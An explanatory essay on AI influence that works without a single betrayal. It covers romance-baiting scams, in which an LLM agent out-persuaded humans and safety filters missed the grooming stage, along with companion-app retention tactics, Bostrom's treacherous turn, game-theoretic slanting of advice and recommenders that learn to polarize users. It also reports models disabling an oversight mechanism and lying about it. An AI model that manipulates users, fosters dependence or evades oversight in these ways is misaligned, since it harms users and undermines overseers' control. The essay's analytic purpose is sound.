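# Why influence without a cash-out moment needs different threat models

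## What is a cash-out moment, and which threat models depend on one?

Much research on manipulation by AI systems models manipulation on fraud, in which someone earns trust over a period and then uses it to take something. The cash-out moment is the single act in which an influencer uses the trust it has built, such as a transfer of money, a leaked password or a betrayal. Some influence has no such moment, because the influencer benefits a little every day for as long as a person stays in a certain condition.

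A romance-baiting scam starts with a text message that appears to be meant for somebody else. Over several weeks, apologies and small talk grow into a friendship or a romance. The scammer mentions profits from cryptocurrency and helps the victim open an account on a fake investment platform. Once the victim has paid in enough, the scammer disappears with the money.

In *Playing Games with My Heart*, Rauh, Blankvoort and colleagues (2026) examined five of the most popular companion apps, which are chatbot products that simulate a personal relationship: Replika, Linky, Paradot, HiWaifu and Nomi. Three of the five give users in-app currency for their first visit of each day. All five nudge people to return regularly, for instance with a message in which the character expresses worry after an absence. These apps succeed on any day the user opens them, without anyone taking the user's savings.

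Companies measure this kind of success directly. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes work at Chai Research, which runs an app for chatting with AI characters. The company's main commercial measure was day-30 retention, the share of users who talk to the chatbot on the thirtieth day after their first conversation. Researchers trained a second, smaller model on past chats to predict whether a user would keep talking and would not ask for a different reply. The chatbot then drafted several replies to each message and sent the one with the highest predicted score. In a trial on new users, day-30 retention was about 30% higher than for the same chatbot without the scoring. The gain came from a slightly different choice at every message, so it can't be traced to any one reply.

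### The terms

Chai's system is an optimizer, meaning a system, or a company running one, that adjusts its behaviour to raise some measured quantity. Here the quantity is engagement, or measured use such as clicks, time spent, messages sent or return visits. Engagement depends on user state, which is what a person currently believes, prefers, feels and habitually does, so far as it affects how they respond to the system. User state can include a habit of opening the app before bed or a sense of responsibility for the character. One woman in the interview study *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026) had a companion that constantly asked her to reassure it of her love.

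Continuing influence is influence that benefits the optimizer a little in every period through the user's ongoing state, rather than through any single act. Whether it also counts as manipulation depends on the definition. Persuasion is usually said to work through honest reasons, and manipulation to work without the person's full awareness or by exploiting a weakness. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report*, draw roughly this distinction and warn that researchers disagree about how to apply it. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) instead defines manipulation as a harmful subset of persuasion in which the influencer deliberately subverts honesty, transparency and the target's autonomy.

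A scammer meets the "deliberately" condition, but a scoring model that has learned which replies keep people talking may not, even if its effect on the user is much the same. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) treats intent as one of four axes, alongside incentives, covertness and harm, so it can account for a system that has a strong incentive to change people but no identifiable plan to do so.

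None of these definitions requires a final act. The expectation of one comes from threat models, which describe who or what could cause harm, by what route, to whom, and what evidence would reveal it. An analyst who expects a theft will look for one, and may reasonably relax when none occurs.

### How a romance-baiting scam builds and spends trust

In *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (USENIX Security 2026), Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues interviewed 145 insiders of scam operations in Southeast Asia and five victims. Most of the insiders were low-level workers, many of them forced into the job by traffickers. The other 30 included team leaders, money launderers and AI specialists.

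The study divides the scam into three stages. In the Hook, workers send "wrong number" texts in bulk, collect basic facts such as job, city and investment experience, and drop anyone who seems poor or sceptical. In the Line, they write to the remaining targets every day for weeks or months, following scripts, offering sympathy, reminding them to eat lunch and hinting at their own wealth. In the Sinker, senior operators take over and bring the victim onto the fake platform. They allow a few small withdrawals so that the gains look real, then press for larger deposits. When the victim tries to withdraw the larger sums, they invent fees and freeze the account.

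The researchers mapped the staffing of one division in Myanmar with about 300 people. 87% of them worked on the Hook and the Line. The other 13% covered the Sinker, management, money laundering and technical support, so the people who take the money made up less than 13% of the staff. These percentages come from a single division and may not hold elsewhere, but the structure seems common, since 127 of the 145 insiders described systematic hand-offs. Syndicates give the Sinker to their most skilled staff because it is short and decisive, and a mistake there can waste weeks of grooming. Most of the labour therefore goes into influence that resembles friendship, and the crime becomes visible at the end.

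All 34 insiders the team interviewed from late 2024 onwards reported daily use of ChatGPT, mainly to polish, translate and draft messages. None reported a Line stage that ran without human workers. They said this was because trafficked labour was still cheaper than paying for access to the models.

Gressel and colleagues simulated the Line to find out whether a model could build trust alone. Twenty-two volunteers chatted over WhatsApp for seven days with two partners, believing both were human. One was an agent built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o, both now well out of date. On the last day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app, which stood in for the fraudulent investment. The agent persuaded 46% of the volunteers to comply, compared with 18% for the human partners. The volunteers also gave the agent higher trust scores in a questionnaire afterwards (p = 0.007).

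The direction of this result is believable, but its size is much less certain. With 22 people, the difference in compliance is roughly ten against four. The human partners had six hours of training, whereas real scam workers have months of practice. The two partners also recommended different apps, the agent a productivity tool and the human a puzzle game, and some people may have preferred the productivity tool. The researchers needed an artificial cash-out, the request on day seven, to observe exploitable trust in anyone's behaviour. Without it, their only data would have been a week of pleasant chat and a questionnaire.

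The test of safety filters supports the same point from the defender's side. For ethical reasons, the team could not send real victims' chats to outside services, so they used GPT-4.1 to write 250 synthetic conversations, each covering seven days of Hook and Line. They ran every message through three commercial filters: Meta's Llama Guard 3, OpenAI's Moderation API and Google's Perspective API. They counted a conversation as flagged if any of its messages set off the filter.

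| Synthetic conversations (250 of each) | Llama Guard 3 | OpenAI Moderation | Perspective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax scam | 97.6% | 0% | 0% |
| E-commerce scam | 75.6% | 0% | 0% |
| Romance baiting, Hook and Line only | 2.0% | 18.8% | 1.6% |
| Ordinary chat | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0% |

Every romance-baiting flag from all three filters was a false alarm, including those behind the 18.8%, so the true detection rate for the Hook and the Line was zero. One filter, for example, had classed an affectionate joke about awkwardness as harassment.

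Llama Guard 3 did far better on the tax and e-commerce scams, in which the scammer threatens the target or presses for money in the text itself. This fits the idea that filters catch the demand and miss the preparation, but the evidence comes from one filter, because the other two caught no scams of any type. The experiment also contained no Sinker dialogues, so it didn't test whether any of the filters would flag the moment when a scammer posing as a loving friend brings up an investment platform.

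Gressel and colleagues recommend software that checks whole conversations for patterns such as fast-growing intimacy followed by a shift to talking about money. This is sensible advice for scams, but the pattern depends on that shift, and a companion app that earns from daily visits builds intimacy without it. Other warning signs are also missing when there is no cash-out.

### The treacherous turn

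The same structure appears on a much larger scale in writing on AI risk. *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, an excerpt from the philosopher's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, describes a hypothetical in which researchers test an early general AI in a sandbox, a closed environment that limits what it can affect. The system cooperates more reliably as it becomes more capable, and the researchers take this as evidence of safety and let it out. In what Bostrom calls the treacherous turn, a system that behaved well while it was weak strikes without warning once it is strong enough to win, and pursues its own goals.

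Good behaviour in the sandbox corresponds closely to the Line in the scam, and the strike corresponds to the cash-out. The argument is a serious problem for testing, because a safe system and a patient treacherous one would produce the same record up to the strike. But it assumes that there is a strike, a betrayal that happens on a particular day and that no survivor would doubt afterwards.

One of Bostrom's variations is closer to the companion app. An AI's goal is to make its project's sponsor happy. At first it gives helpful answers, shows a delightful personality and earns money. Later it works out that electrodes in the pleasure centres of the sponsor's brain would achieve the goal more fully, and it uses them as soon as no one can stop it. The goal is an ongoing state of a person, but the AI's behaviour still changes suddenly because a drastically better method becomes available all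 at once. If the system had only gradual methods, such as a slightly warmer tone one month and a little more reliance on its advice the next, it could increase the sponsor's happiness for years without any day standing out as the day it turned. Whether a threat has a cash-out moment therefore depends on the optimizer's available methods as well as its goal.

Current safety assessments lean towards threats with a cash-out moment. In their chapter on loss of control, Bengio and colleagues concentrate on active scenarios, in which AI systems themselves undermine human control. Several of the capabilities they list, such as AI systems evading oversight or copying themselves, correspond to acts that an evaluator can try to provoke in a laboratory. In one experiment they describe, models told to reach a goal "at all costs" switched off a simulated oversight mechanism and then made false statements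 about it. The chapter mostly leaves out passive loss of control, in which people come to rely on AI so heavily that their control weakens. The report's discussion of manipulation includes threats with and without a cash-out. Criminals who trick people into sending money or sensitive information need one, but products that developers optimized for engagement can foster psychological dependence without it.

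### Are subscriptions and advertising cash-outs too?

One could object that the companies behind companion apps also cash out, only in instalments. Rauh and colleagues found many attempts to sell to users. HiWaifu plays an unskippable full-screen video ad every time a chat opens. Linky puts its daily reward on the subscription page. In Replika, the companion's avatar stands behind the subscription offer and responds warmly when the user buys things for it. Chai Research reports on its website that revenue reached $70 million a year in 2026, and it lists higher user revenue and screentime as goals of its recent model training.

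The objection is right about the money, but a company can collect money without spending its influence. When a victim moves savings onto a fake platform, the syndicate vanishes and the victim learns that the friendship was a way to get the money, which destroys the trust that led to the payment. Someone who pays for a monthly subscription in March still has the habit and the attachment in April, and the company would lose by doing anything to end them. Showing an ad before a chat also leaves them intact. The company takes in money continually and never trades the relationship for a payment that exposes it.

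The distinction is less sharp in practice. The Sinker usually involves several payments, so "single act" is shorthand for a short final stage that destroys the relationship. Companion apps also have moments of open pressure. When the researchers told Nomi they were about to unsubscribe and delete the app, its reply included "Wait, please don't go!" An auditor can record a message like that. But the message draws on attachment to keep the relationship going, and a company could remove every such message and still have the daily rewards and the notifications that express worry.

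Billing practices also leave evidence, such as app-store reviews in which users complained about hidden prices and subscriptions they could not cancel. A regulator can act on these complaints, but they are about billing, and a company with clear prices and one-click cancellation could still be shaping its users' habits and feelings every day. Rauh and colleagues did not try to find out whether these five apps do this. They followed a script as new users and recorded the apps' design without measuring its effects on anyone.

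### Who spends the influence

The examples so far fall into three cases. The first is a single extraction, in which one party builds trust and then exploits it in one act, or a short run of acts, that ends the relationship. Romance baiting, the treacherous turn and phishing for a password are all examples. Evidence does emerge, but late, and often too late to help the victim.

With continuing influence, the party that shapes the user's state also keeps benefiting from it. A companion app trained to get users to return is the clearest example. Any harm lies in what the user's life gradually becomes, and seeing it requires comparing that life with the one the user would otherwise have led.

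One party can also build influence that another later cashes out. In a scam compound, a worker whose job was to keep victims interested told interviewers "I do not know how they cheat the money", because another team took over the account once the relationship was stable. The syndicate had planned both stages, so this is still a single extraction. But influence can also be built without any plan to exploit it. A company might train a companion purely for return visits until millions of people rely on it, after which a new owner, a government or an intruder gains control over what it tells them. Before that change of control, an investigator who looked only at the companion's builder would find an ordinary case of continuing influence and no intention to betray anyone. Bostrom describes a planned version in which an AI that expects to be terminated deliberately malfunctions in a reassuring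 way, so that its engineers place more trust in the next system, which will have similar goals.

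## What does game theory predict when the influencer expects to keep playing?

Economists have modelled trust and betrayal since the 1980s, usually as a game between an adviser, who knows something useful, and a listener, who has to decide what to do. The adviser's messages are "cheap talk", meaning that sending them doesn't reduce his payoff and no contract binds him to tell the truth. If the two meet only once, the outcome depends on how close their interests are. Morris (1997) summarizes the standard result that an adviser who wants roughly what the listener wants may tell the truth, but one with very different aims ends up "babbling", or sending messages that carry no information. The listener ignores him because she knows he would say the same thing whatever the facts were.

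When an adviser and the person he advises meet repeatedly, each round adds to the record she uses to predict his behavior, and that prediction is his reputation. If he lies now, she may stop listening to him later. How much that matters to him depends on his discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much a reward one round later counts compared with a reward now. An adviser who expects the relationship to end soon, for any reason, has a low discount factor.

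### One big lie

Suppose honest advice earns the adviser 1 a round. A lie earns him 5 at once, but the listener then leaves and he earns nothing afterwards. With a discount factor of δ, permanent honesty is worth 1 + δ + δ² + … = 1/(1 − δ). This is more than 5 whenever δ is above 0.8, so a fairly patient adviser stays honest out of self-interest, even if he has no moral objection to lying and no contract forbids it.

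The size of the temptation matters as well as patience. At a discount factor of 0.95, honesty is worth 20, so a lie that yields 5 is a bad choice. Patience favors honesty only if honesty earns something. The scam syndicates that Gressel and colleagues studied earned nothing during the weeks of friendly chat, so no amount of patience would have made them honest, whereas a companion app can earn money every day it chats with a user.

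If both players know which round is last, the adviser has no future payoffs to lose in that round, so lying gets him 5 instead of 1 whatever his discount factor. A listener who works this out will ignore him in the last round. The round before is then his last chance to lie successfully, so he lies there, and she ignores him in that round too. The same reasoning, which game theorists call backward induction, applies to each earlier round, so she can't trust him even in the first.

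People build reputations even in dealings they know will end. Kreps and Wilson (1982), in *Reputation and Imperfect Information*, showed that earlier models failed to predict this because they assumed each side knows the other's payoffs exactly. When they added a small amount of doubt about those payoffs, a reputation was worth building until close to the end.

### An enemy who behaves like a friend

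Sobel (1985), in *A Theory of Credibility*, studied a listener who doesn't know whether her adviser is a friend, who shares her interests, or an enemy, who wants the opposite. She can judge him only by what he does, so an enemy gives her accurate and valuable information as long as her trust is worth more to him than the gain from a lie. When the stakes are high enough, he lies to "cash in" on his reputation, in Sobel's phrase. With a discount factor of 0.95 and the payoffs above, the enemy would tell the truth in every round where the payoff from lying was 5 or 15, and lie once it was well over 20. Bils, Judd and Smith (2024) describe the same sequence as typical of this literature, with advisers building trust early and exploiting it later, which destroys it.

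*Reputation Pays* (Salonen and Wiberg, 1987) works through a five-round version. In each round, a board fills a post. A dull candidate always gives the board 0.5. A more talented one gives it 1 by following the policy the board likes, or 0 by following another policy. The board thinks there is a one in three chance that the talented candidate sincerely shares its taste. An insincere candidate gains 1 point in any round from following the other policy, but gains 2 from holding the post.

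If there were only one round, the board would choose the dull candidate. Over five rounds, it chooses the talented one for the first four. An insincere candidate follows the board's policy for three rounds, follows it with probability one half in the fourth, and follows their own preference in the fifth. Good behaviour in the fourth round raises the board's confidence that the candidate is sincere from one in three to one in two, which leaves it indifferent between the two candidates for the last round. On these payoffs, the board can expect about 3.9 points over the five rounds even if the talented candidate is insincere, compared with 2.5 from the dull candidate.

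### The case for trusting a lasting relationship

One hopeful reading of that number is that a listener whose adviser is secretly an enemy still gets good advice most of the time, because he needs her trust. Nobody has to discover his motives for this to happen. Sobel offers the theory as a justification for long-term arrangements without binding contracts. The incentive to give good advice gets stronger the longer both sides expect to continue, and a company that hopes to keep its customers for years has the same incentive.

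Size should also make lies easier to catch. A scammer deals with each victim in private, but a company with a million users could be caught by any of them. If each user independently had a one in a million chance per day of spotting a lie and proving it in public, somebody would do so on about 63% of days.

Some evidence suggests that people respond to these incentives. In an experiment reported in *Fool Me Once* (Cooper, Hamman and Weber, 2020), leaders had private information about a joint investment that often benefited them more than their followers. To protect their credibility, the leaders sometimes chose not to recommend it, even when a recommendation might have paid.

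A case from finance also supports this. Brokerages have reasons to be too optimistic about the investments they recommend. In 2002, the industry's self-regulator in the United States made them publish the overall distribution of their recommendations. According to research cited in *Persuasion for the Long Run* (Best and Quigley, 2017), "Buy" calls fell from 60% to 42% of the total, and share prices began to respond more strongly to those that remained. This is what one would expect if scarcer praise was easier to believe. The rule came soon after the dot-com crash, along with other reforms, so it probably wasn't the only cause of these changes.

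On this view, the continuing relationship restrains an influencer with no cash-out moment. The argument works well for lies that people can detect.

### Small slants

Now suppose the adviser slants each piece of advice slightly in his own favour and never tells a big lie. He earns 1.2 a round until the listener notices and leaves. If she notices with probability p in each round, slanting is worth 1.2/(1 − δ(1 − p)). At a discount factor of 0.95, this beats honesty if p is below about 1.05%, which means she takes more than 95 rounds to notice on average.

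| Chance of detection per round | Value of slanting | Value of honesty |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 24.0 | 20 |
| 0.5% | 21.9 | 20 |
| 1% | 20.2 | 20 |
| 2% | 17.4 | 20 |
| 5% | 12.3 | 20 |

The influencer's patience still helps the listener here. At a discount factor of 0.99, the influencer gains from slanting only if the chance of detection is below about 0.2%. But if the listener can never detect the slant, slanting is better for the influencer than honesty at every discount factor.

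The calculation also assumes that she leaves when she notices. Suppose she complains but stays, and the adviser goes back to earning 1 a round from honest advice. Slanting then leaves him better off even if she is certain to notice in the first round, because he keeps the extra 0.2 and loses nothing. Someone attached to a companion app may well complain but stay.

Noise can keep the chance of detection low for a long time. *Using Privileged Information To Manipulate Markets* (Benabou and Laroque, 1992) extends Sobel's model to advisers whose private information is imperfect, such as financial gurus and company insiders. An honest guru is sometimes wrong, so a wrong forecast doesn't prove dishonesty. Opportunists can therefore manipulate prices repeatedly "without ever being fully found out".

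By a rough calculation, noise can hide a slightly dishonest forecaster for years. Suppose an honest forecaster is right 70% of the time. A forecaster who reverses every call is right 30% of the time, and about ten forecasts are usually enough to expose him. If he instead shades his calls just enough to be right 67% of the time, a statistical test that wrongly flags 5% of honest forecasters would need nearly 1,500 forecasts, or about four years at one a day, to have an 80% chance of catching him.

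Benabou and Laroque conclude that where people cannot easily verify the truth, regulators may need to restrict trading by insiders. This remedy removes the reason to mislead rather than improving detection.

### What the listener can check

A public record pools many people's experience, so it might reveal what one listener misses. Best and Quigley's main example is a seller who meets a new customer each round. One item in three is good. A good item is worth 3 to the customer and a bad one is worth 1. The price is 2, and the seller earns 1 per sale. A customer buys only if she thinks the item is at least as likely to be good as bad.

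An honest seller makes a sale in a third of the rounds. He would do better if he could commit to recommending every good item and half of the bad ones. Half of the recommended items would then be good, which is just enough for customers to buy, so he would make a sale in two-thirds of the rounds. The customers would gain nothing on average.

A complete public record makes this slant unprofitable. Customers who see the whole history believe the seller only if a lie would cost him at least as much in future sales as it earns now. They therefore have to stop listening for a while after each bad review, and the lost sales cancel out his gain from lying. At best he averages a third of a sale per round, the same as if he were honest, so the record offers some protection but gives him no positive reason to prefer honesty.

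If reviews are noisy, the record also hurts honest sellers. When one review in four is wrong, an honest seller's average falls from 0.33 to 0.22, because customers punish him for other customers' mistakes. Morris found another way reputation can work against honesty. In one of his examples, a social scientist who is not racist believes in a policy that many racists also support. If she recommends it, the policy maker will trust her less in future, so she may recommend something else even though she cares only about good policy.

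Online markets often publish a summary, such as a star rating, instead of a seller's full history. The published version of *Persuasion for the long run* (2024) shows that a coarse record can support any pattern of communication that the seller prefers to one-off cheap talk, without the breakdowns in trust. The 2017 version describes a possible design in which a rating site leaves a seller's "good" rating in place for many rounds, then runs a statistical test on the whole period. Customers see only the rating and don't know when the next test will come.

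The same arrangement can support either full honesty or the slant the seller likes best. Economists would count either outcome as an efficiency gain because trade no longer breaks down, but in the second case the seller takes the whole gain. How the record is designed therefore matters at least as much as whether it exists. An app store's star ratings are an even weaker check on influence, because they record how satisfied users felt, not whether anyone misled them.

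Jain (2026), in *Dynamic Cheap Talk Without Feedback*, models a case where the adviser doesn't see what the listener does, and the listener never sees the true facts, so she can't find out whether his advice was right. She can only count his messages. She knows how often each one should appear, and once a message has used up its quota, she responds to it as if she had received a different one.

With Best and Quigley's numbers, the customer would accept the seller saying "buy" two times in three. This limit stops him from recommending everything, but not from recommending all the bad items and none of the good ones, since he would still say "buy" two times in three. Jain proves that when each round's facts are independent of the last, the listener cannot detect any deviation that keeps the frequencies right. When the facts persist from one round to the next, she can run better tests and catch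 some of these deviations.

A seller who earns the same on every sale has no reason to replace good items with bad ones. Jain shows that such a seller can do as well over time as if he could commit to the slant he prefers. If he earned more on bad items, he would make the switch, and customers who expected this would have no reason to listen to him.

The result depends on how strictly equilibrium is defined. Jain allows both players small departures from their best option, so the listener can enforce a quota even when she would do better at that moment to follow the message. Kuvalekar, Lipnowski and Ramos (2022) used a stricter definition and found that this kind of seller gains nothing from repetition.

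The 2002 brokerage rule was also a frequency check. It could expose a firm that rated shares "Buy" too often but not, on its own, one that gave that rating to the wrong shares.

In these models, a patient adviser can end up lying at a steady rate instead of betraying the listener once. Mathevet, Pearce and Stacchetti (2022), in *Reputation for a Degree of Honesty*, study an adviser who wants the listener to choose the same action whatever the facts are. The listener thinks he may be the kind of person who always lies at a fixed rate, and he can build a reputation for being that person. If his reputation becomes very high, he cashes in much as Sobel's enemy does, lying with certainty while the listener still believes him.

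Over any fixed number of early rounds, a very patient adviser lies at close to the rate he would have chosen if he could commit to one. This holds provided that he lies more as his reputation improves, as he nearly always did in their computations. If one item in three is good, he would commit to recommending half of the bad ones, the same share as in Best and Quigley's example. His listeners know roughly how often he lies, but they follow his advice because it is still slightly better than none.

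### Glossy products

The listeners in these models are good statisticians, but Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues (2025), in *When Big Data Enables Behavioral Manipulation*, consider a user who learns more slowly and can be misled by appearances. In each period, a platform offers her one of several products, and she gradually learns how good it is. What she learns also depends on the product's "glossiness", which is anything that makes it look better than it is, such as attractive packaging or a bias that leads people to overrate certain kinds of goods. In *How AI Could Potentially Manipulate Consumers*, from Duke's Fuqua School of Business, Makhdoumi gives the mechanisms behind impulse buying as an example of what platforms can predict.

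The platform's advantage comes from other people's data. *A model of behavioral manipulation*, a 2023 working paper, explains that the platform can learn from similar users which products will seem glossy to a particular user. It also learns which products are good, so the same data could help or harm her. The outcome depends on how long the gloss lasts. If it wears off quickly, the platform has little time to exploit it, and AI benefits the user. If it lasts, the platform does better by steering her towards glossy products, and she ends up worse off.

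A simplified example shows why duration matters. Suppose a plain product is worth 6 a month to the user and appears to be worth 6, while a glossy one is worth 4 but appears to be worth 7. Each month the platform earns what the product appears to be worth, and the user leaves for good once she notices that the glossy product is worth less than it seemed. With a monthly discount factor of 0.95, the plain product is worth 120 to the platform. The glossy one is worth more only if she takes at least 38 months to notice, and during that time she loses 2 a month compared with using the plain product.

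Acemoglu and colleagues also find that a larger range of products can make the manipulation worse, because the platform can offer more glossy, low-quality items. In the simplified example, the platform could move the user on to a new glossy product before the old one disappointed her, so no single product would need to stay glossy for 38 months. More choice usually helps consumers, but here it gives the platform more ways to delay their learning that the products are bad.

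The model is theoretical, and Acemoglu and colleagues don't measure how long gloss lasts on any real platform. In a companion app, it might last longer for some features than for others. A user may see through a flashy avatar in a week but go on believing for years that the character understands her.

### Holding attention without lying

In all the models so far, the listener would be better off if the adviser stopped misleading her. *Engagement Maximization* (Hébert and Zhong, 2022) presents a model without deception. The user is rational, knows how the platform chooses what to show her, and can leave whenever she likes. Everything the platform tells her is accurate in the statistical sense that she draws the right conclusions from it. The platform profits from her attention, so it chooses what to show her, and when, to keep her there longer.

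In the example, a user chooses between two actions, one right and one wrong, with no idea which is which. The right one is worth +1 and the wrong one −1, and she loses 2 per unit of time she waits. She can absorb information only at a limited rate, so she can have frequent rough hints or rare precise ones. If she chose for herself, she would pick a hint that is right about 73% of the time and act as soon as it came. After subtracting the loss from waiting, she would expect to gain about 0.24.

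The platform prefers to offer a hint that is right about 92% of the time. This hint takes roughly 3.6 times as long to arrive, and the user's expected gain falls to 0.02. She still stays, because she expects zero from guessing now. If the hints become slightly rarer and more precise, her gain falls to zero too. Hébert and Zhong prove that, in general, the platform in their main model keeps the user for as long as possible and leaves her no better off than if she had decided without any information.

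The paper interprets the best strategy for a news feed as showing mostly irrelevant items and a few highly informative ones. The user also leaves with more extreme beliefs than she would have chosen to acquire, because the platform keeps her until she is surer than she needs to be. The paper loosely compares this to encouraging people down "rabbit holes".

Reputation does nothing to discipline this platform. It never needs to promise the user a better time later, so it has no promise to break, and her threat to leave has already shaped what it offers. A record of its accuracy would show nothing wrong. In Che, Kim and Mierendorff's *Keeping the Listener Engaged* (2020), by contrast, the persuader wants the listener to take one particular action, and persuading her takes effort. He needs her attention only as a means to that action, whereas Hébert and Zhong's platform profits from attention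 itself.

The result may not describe real feeds, because it assumes that the platform knows the user's preferences perfectly and can design every signal she receives. When Hébert and Zhong limit the available signals, she can keep some of the benefit. In some cases where her beliefs can change only gradually, her interests match the platform's and she keeps all of it. They also note that a platform that could commit to an information service and sell it would provide what the user wants, because it could charge more for a better service. A subscription might therefore help, though a company that depends on monthly renewals would still have a reason to hold the user's attention.

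A rational user would leave a platform that made her worse off, so the most the platform can do is waste the benefit she could have had. It can harm her only if she overestimates what she gets from it. Hébert and Zhong allow for this, since the value she places on information in their model could come from a mistaken belief about its worth. The platform could then keep her until her perceived gain fell to zero, and by that time her real gain would be negative.

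Nearly all of this work treats the listener's interests as fixed, and most of it assumes that she can eventually tell when someone has misled her. Benabou and Laroque weaken the second assumption, and Jain's listener never sees the facts, but in both models the listener wants the same things in the last round as in the first. That is why an economist can say how much the slant harmed her. The 1.05% threshold in the earlier example also depends on the listener judging the advice in round 95 by the standards she had in round 1. If the system has gradually changed what she wants, she may find no fault with the same advice, even with nothing hidden from her.

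## How can a system that maximizes long-run engagement learn to change its users?

Reinforcement learning trains software by trial and error. The software takes an action, receives a score for the result, and gradually shifts towards actions that lead to higher total scores. When the score measures engagement, a recommender system can learn to change what its users like, even if nobody programs it to, because users with different tastes may click more.

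Engineers who apply the method to recommendation specify four things. The state is the system's record of the user, usually recent recommendations and clicks. The action is the next item or set of items it shows. The reward might be 1 for a click and 0 otherwise. The discount factor sets how much future rewards count, as in a repeated game. A system with a discount factor of 0 is myopic, meaning that only the immediate click counts.

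A recommender system records what users click on, but not why. Kasirzadeh and Evans (2023), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, give the example of two students, Alice and Bob, who click on the same three articles about student politics. Alice is interested in politics, while Bob clicked because his friends were in the cover photos. Their records are identical, but Alice is more likely to click on an article about federal politics. This difference is part of their user state, which the system never observes directly. The user state drives clicks, and it also changes in response to what the system shows. A recommendation can therefore raise the total reward by suiting the user's present tastes or by changing those tastes so that the user clicks more later on, and the reward counts both kinds of click equally.

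Systems that look this far ahead are already in use. *Reinforcing User Retention in a Billion Scale Short Video Recommender System* (Cai, Zuo and colleagues, 2023) describes one at Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video app. It learns to shorten the time between a user's visits, and a discount factor of 0.95 per visit worked best of the values tested. At that setting, a visit 20 sessions ahead still has about 36% of the weight of the next one. In a live trial, users opened the app 0.45% more often than under the company's previous tuning method. The learned policy sets eight weights, which determine how much predicted watch time, likes, comments and so on count in the ranking, rather than picking videos directly. This control is fairly coarse, and the trial measured visits and retention rather than changes in taste.

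### When changing the user pays

Suppose a user clicks items she favours with probability 0.4 and all others with probability 0.1. If the system shows her five unfavoured items in a row, she reacts against them, and her chance of clicking a favoured item rises permanently to 0.6. Those five items bring in 0.5 expected clicks instead of 2, a loss of 1.5. Each favoured item shown afterwards brings in 0.2 more expected clicks than before, which makes up the loss after 7.5 steps. Over 30 steps, the expected total is 15.5 clicks if the system starts with the five unfavoured items and 12 if it shows only favoured ones.

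With no final step, the better strategy depends on the discount factor δ. Showing only favoured items is worth 0.4/(1 − δ), and starting with the five unfavoured ones is worth (0.1 + 0.5δ⁵)/(1 − δ). Starting with the unfavoured items is better when δ⁵ is above 0.6, which means δ is above about 0.903.

| Discount factor | Favoured items only | Five unfavoured items first |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
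| 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.23 |
| 0.9 | 4.00 | 3.95 |
| 0.95 | 8.00 | 9.74 |
| 0.99 | 40.0 | 57.5 |

Patience helped to keep Sobel's adviser honest. But a system that maximizes long-run engagement tells the user no lie that she could discover, and it gains more by changing her when it puts more weight on her future clicks.

The gain is also spread over every later step. After the fifth item, the system shows her only things she likes, and she clicks on more of them than before. She might well say that the recommendations had improved. An auditor who checked any one of these later recommendations would find that it suited her. The five early items might look suspicious in hindsight, but a short run of misses is normal because recommender systems often show people unfamiliar things to learn their tastes.

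This works only if the change in her tastes lasts long enough. If the extra 0.2 clicks shrink by a fixed fraction at each step, the total gain is 0.2 divided by that fraction. At 5% a step, the total is 4 clicks, so the detour can still gain more than the 1.5 clicks it loses. Above about 13% a step, the system never recovers those 1.5 clicks, even if it values future clicks as much as present ones.

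Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) prove a more general result in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. Their model has a user with two possible sets of preferences, and a system that can irreversibly switch the user from one to the other. If the best average reward is higher after the switch than without it, then over a long enough horizon every optimal policy makes the switch. In one of their examples, a system can show conspiracy theories to Bob, who dislikes them. The system loses 100 points for showing the first one, but doing so turns Bob into a conspiracy theorist, and the system gains 100 points for each one it shows him after that. Influencing him is therefore worthwhile if the interaction lasts at least three steps.

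The theorem describes optimal policies, but a real training run may stop well short of the optimum. Kasirzadeh and Evans used simulations to test whether an ordinary learning algorithm would find such a strategy by itself.

### A recommender that learned to polarize

In work first circulated in 2021, Kasirzadeh and Evans use the term user tampering for a learned policy of changing users' preferences because the changed users yield more reward later. In their simulation, a recommender makes 30 recommendations to one user, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. It gets one point per click, with a discount factor of 0.999. It records only six numbers, which are how many items it has shown from each kind of source and how many of those the user clicked.

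The simulation has five users. The "strong left" user clicks left-wing items with probability 0.4 and all other items with probability 0.1, as in the example above, and the "strong right" user is the mirror image. The other three are a moderate on each side and a centrist. The recommender isn't given these probabilities and has to infer them from clicks.

The system used Q-learning, an algorithm that keeps a running estimate of the long-run reward from each action in each state. Industrial systems tend to use deep Q-learning, which replaces the table of estimates with a neural network. Kasirzadeh and Evans chose the plain version because it provably converges on the best policy, so if tampering increased long-run reward, the algorithm ought to find it.

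The trained recommender profiled left-wing users for roughly the first quarter of the session, mostly by showing them left-wing and centrist items and recording their responses. In the second quarter it polarized them, mainly with right-wing items that they seldom clicked. In the second half it satisfied them with left-wing items, which they now clicked more often. It did the same with right-wing users, with left and right swapped. It left the centrist user alone because it could not change that user's tastes. The same phases appeared with users who were not in the training, including an "extremely left" and an "extremely right" one.

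The researchers built the effect into the simulation. Whenever a partisan user sees an item from the opposing side, the program multiplies their probability of clicking items from their own side by a random factor that averages more than 1, capping the probability at 0.75. The researchers based this on field research in which exposure to opposing views on social media increased polarization, and they acknowledge that their version is greatly simplified. In the simulation, polarization never wears off and nobody closes the app after a run of irritating articles. Both choices make tampering more rewarding for the algorithm than it might be on a real platform. The experiment is good evidence that a standard algorithm will learn to use an effect like this if it exists, but it doesn't test whether real users respond this way.

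A much cruder policy earned a similar reward. It recommended at random for the first third of the session and then stuck with whichever source had done best. Kasirzadeh and Evans find this worrying, because training repeatedly converged on the polarizing strategy even though a less manipulative one was nearly as good. It could also be mildly good news, since a platform might be able to give up tampering without losing much engagement. But the crude policy also polarized users somewhat by accident, because about a third of its random recommendations came from the opposing side, and some of its reward probably came from that polarization.

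### Means and side effects

Any recommender affects its users, so Kasirzadeh and Evans propose a counterfactual test to separate tampering from ordinary influence. The test compares the policy a system has learned with the policy the same training would have produced if recommendations had no effect on users' later preferences. If the two policies would make different recommendations in any situation, the system is exploiting user tampering.

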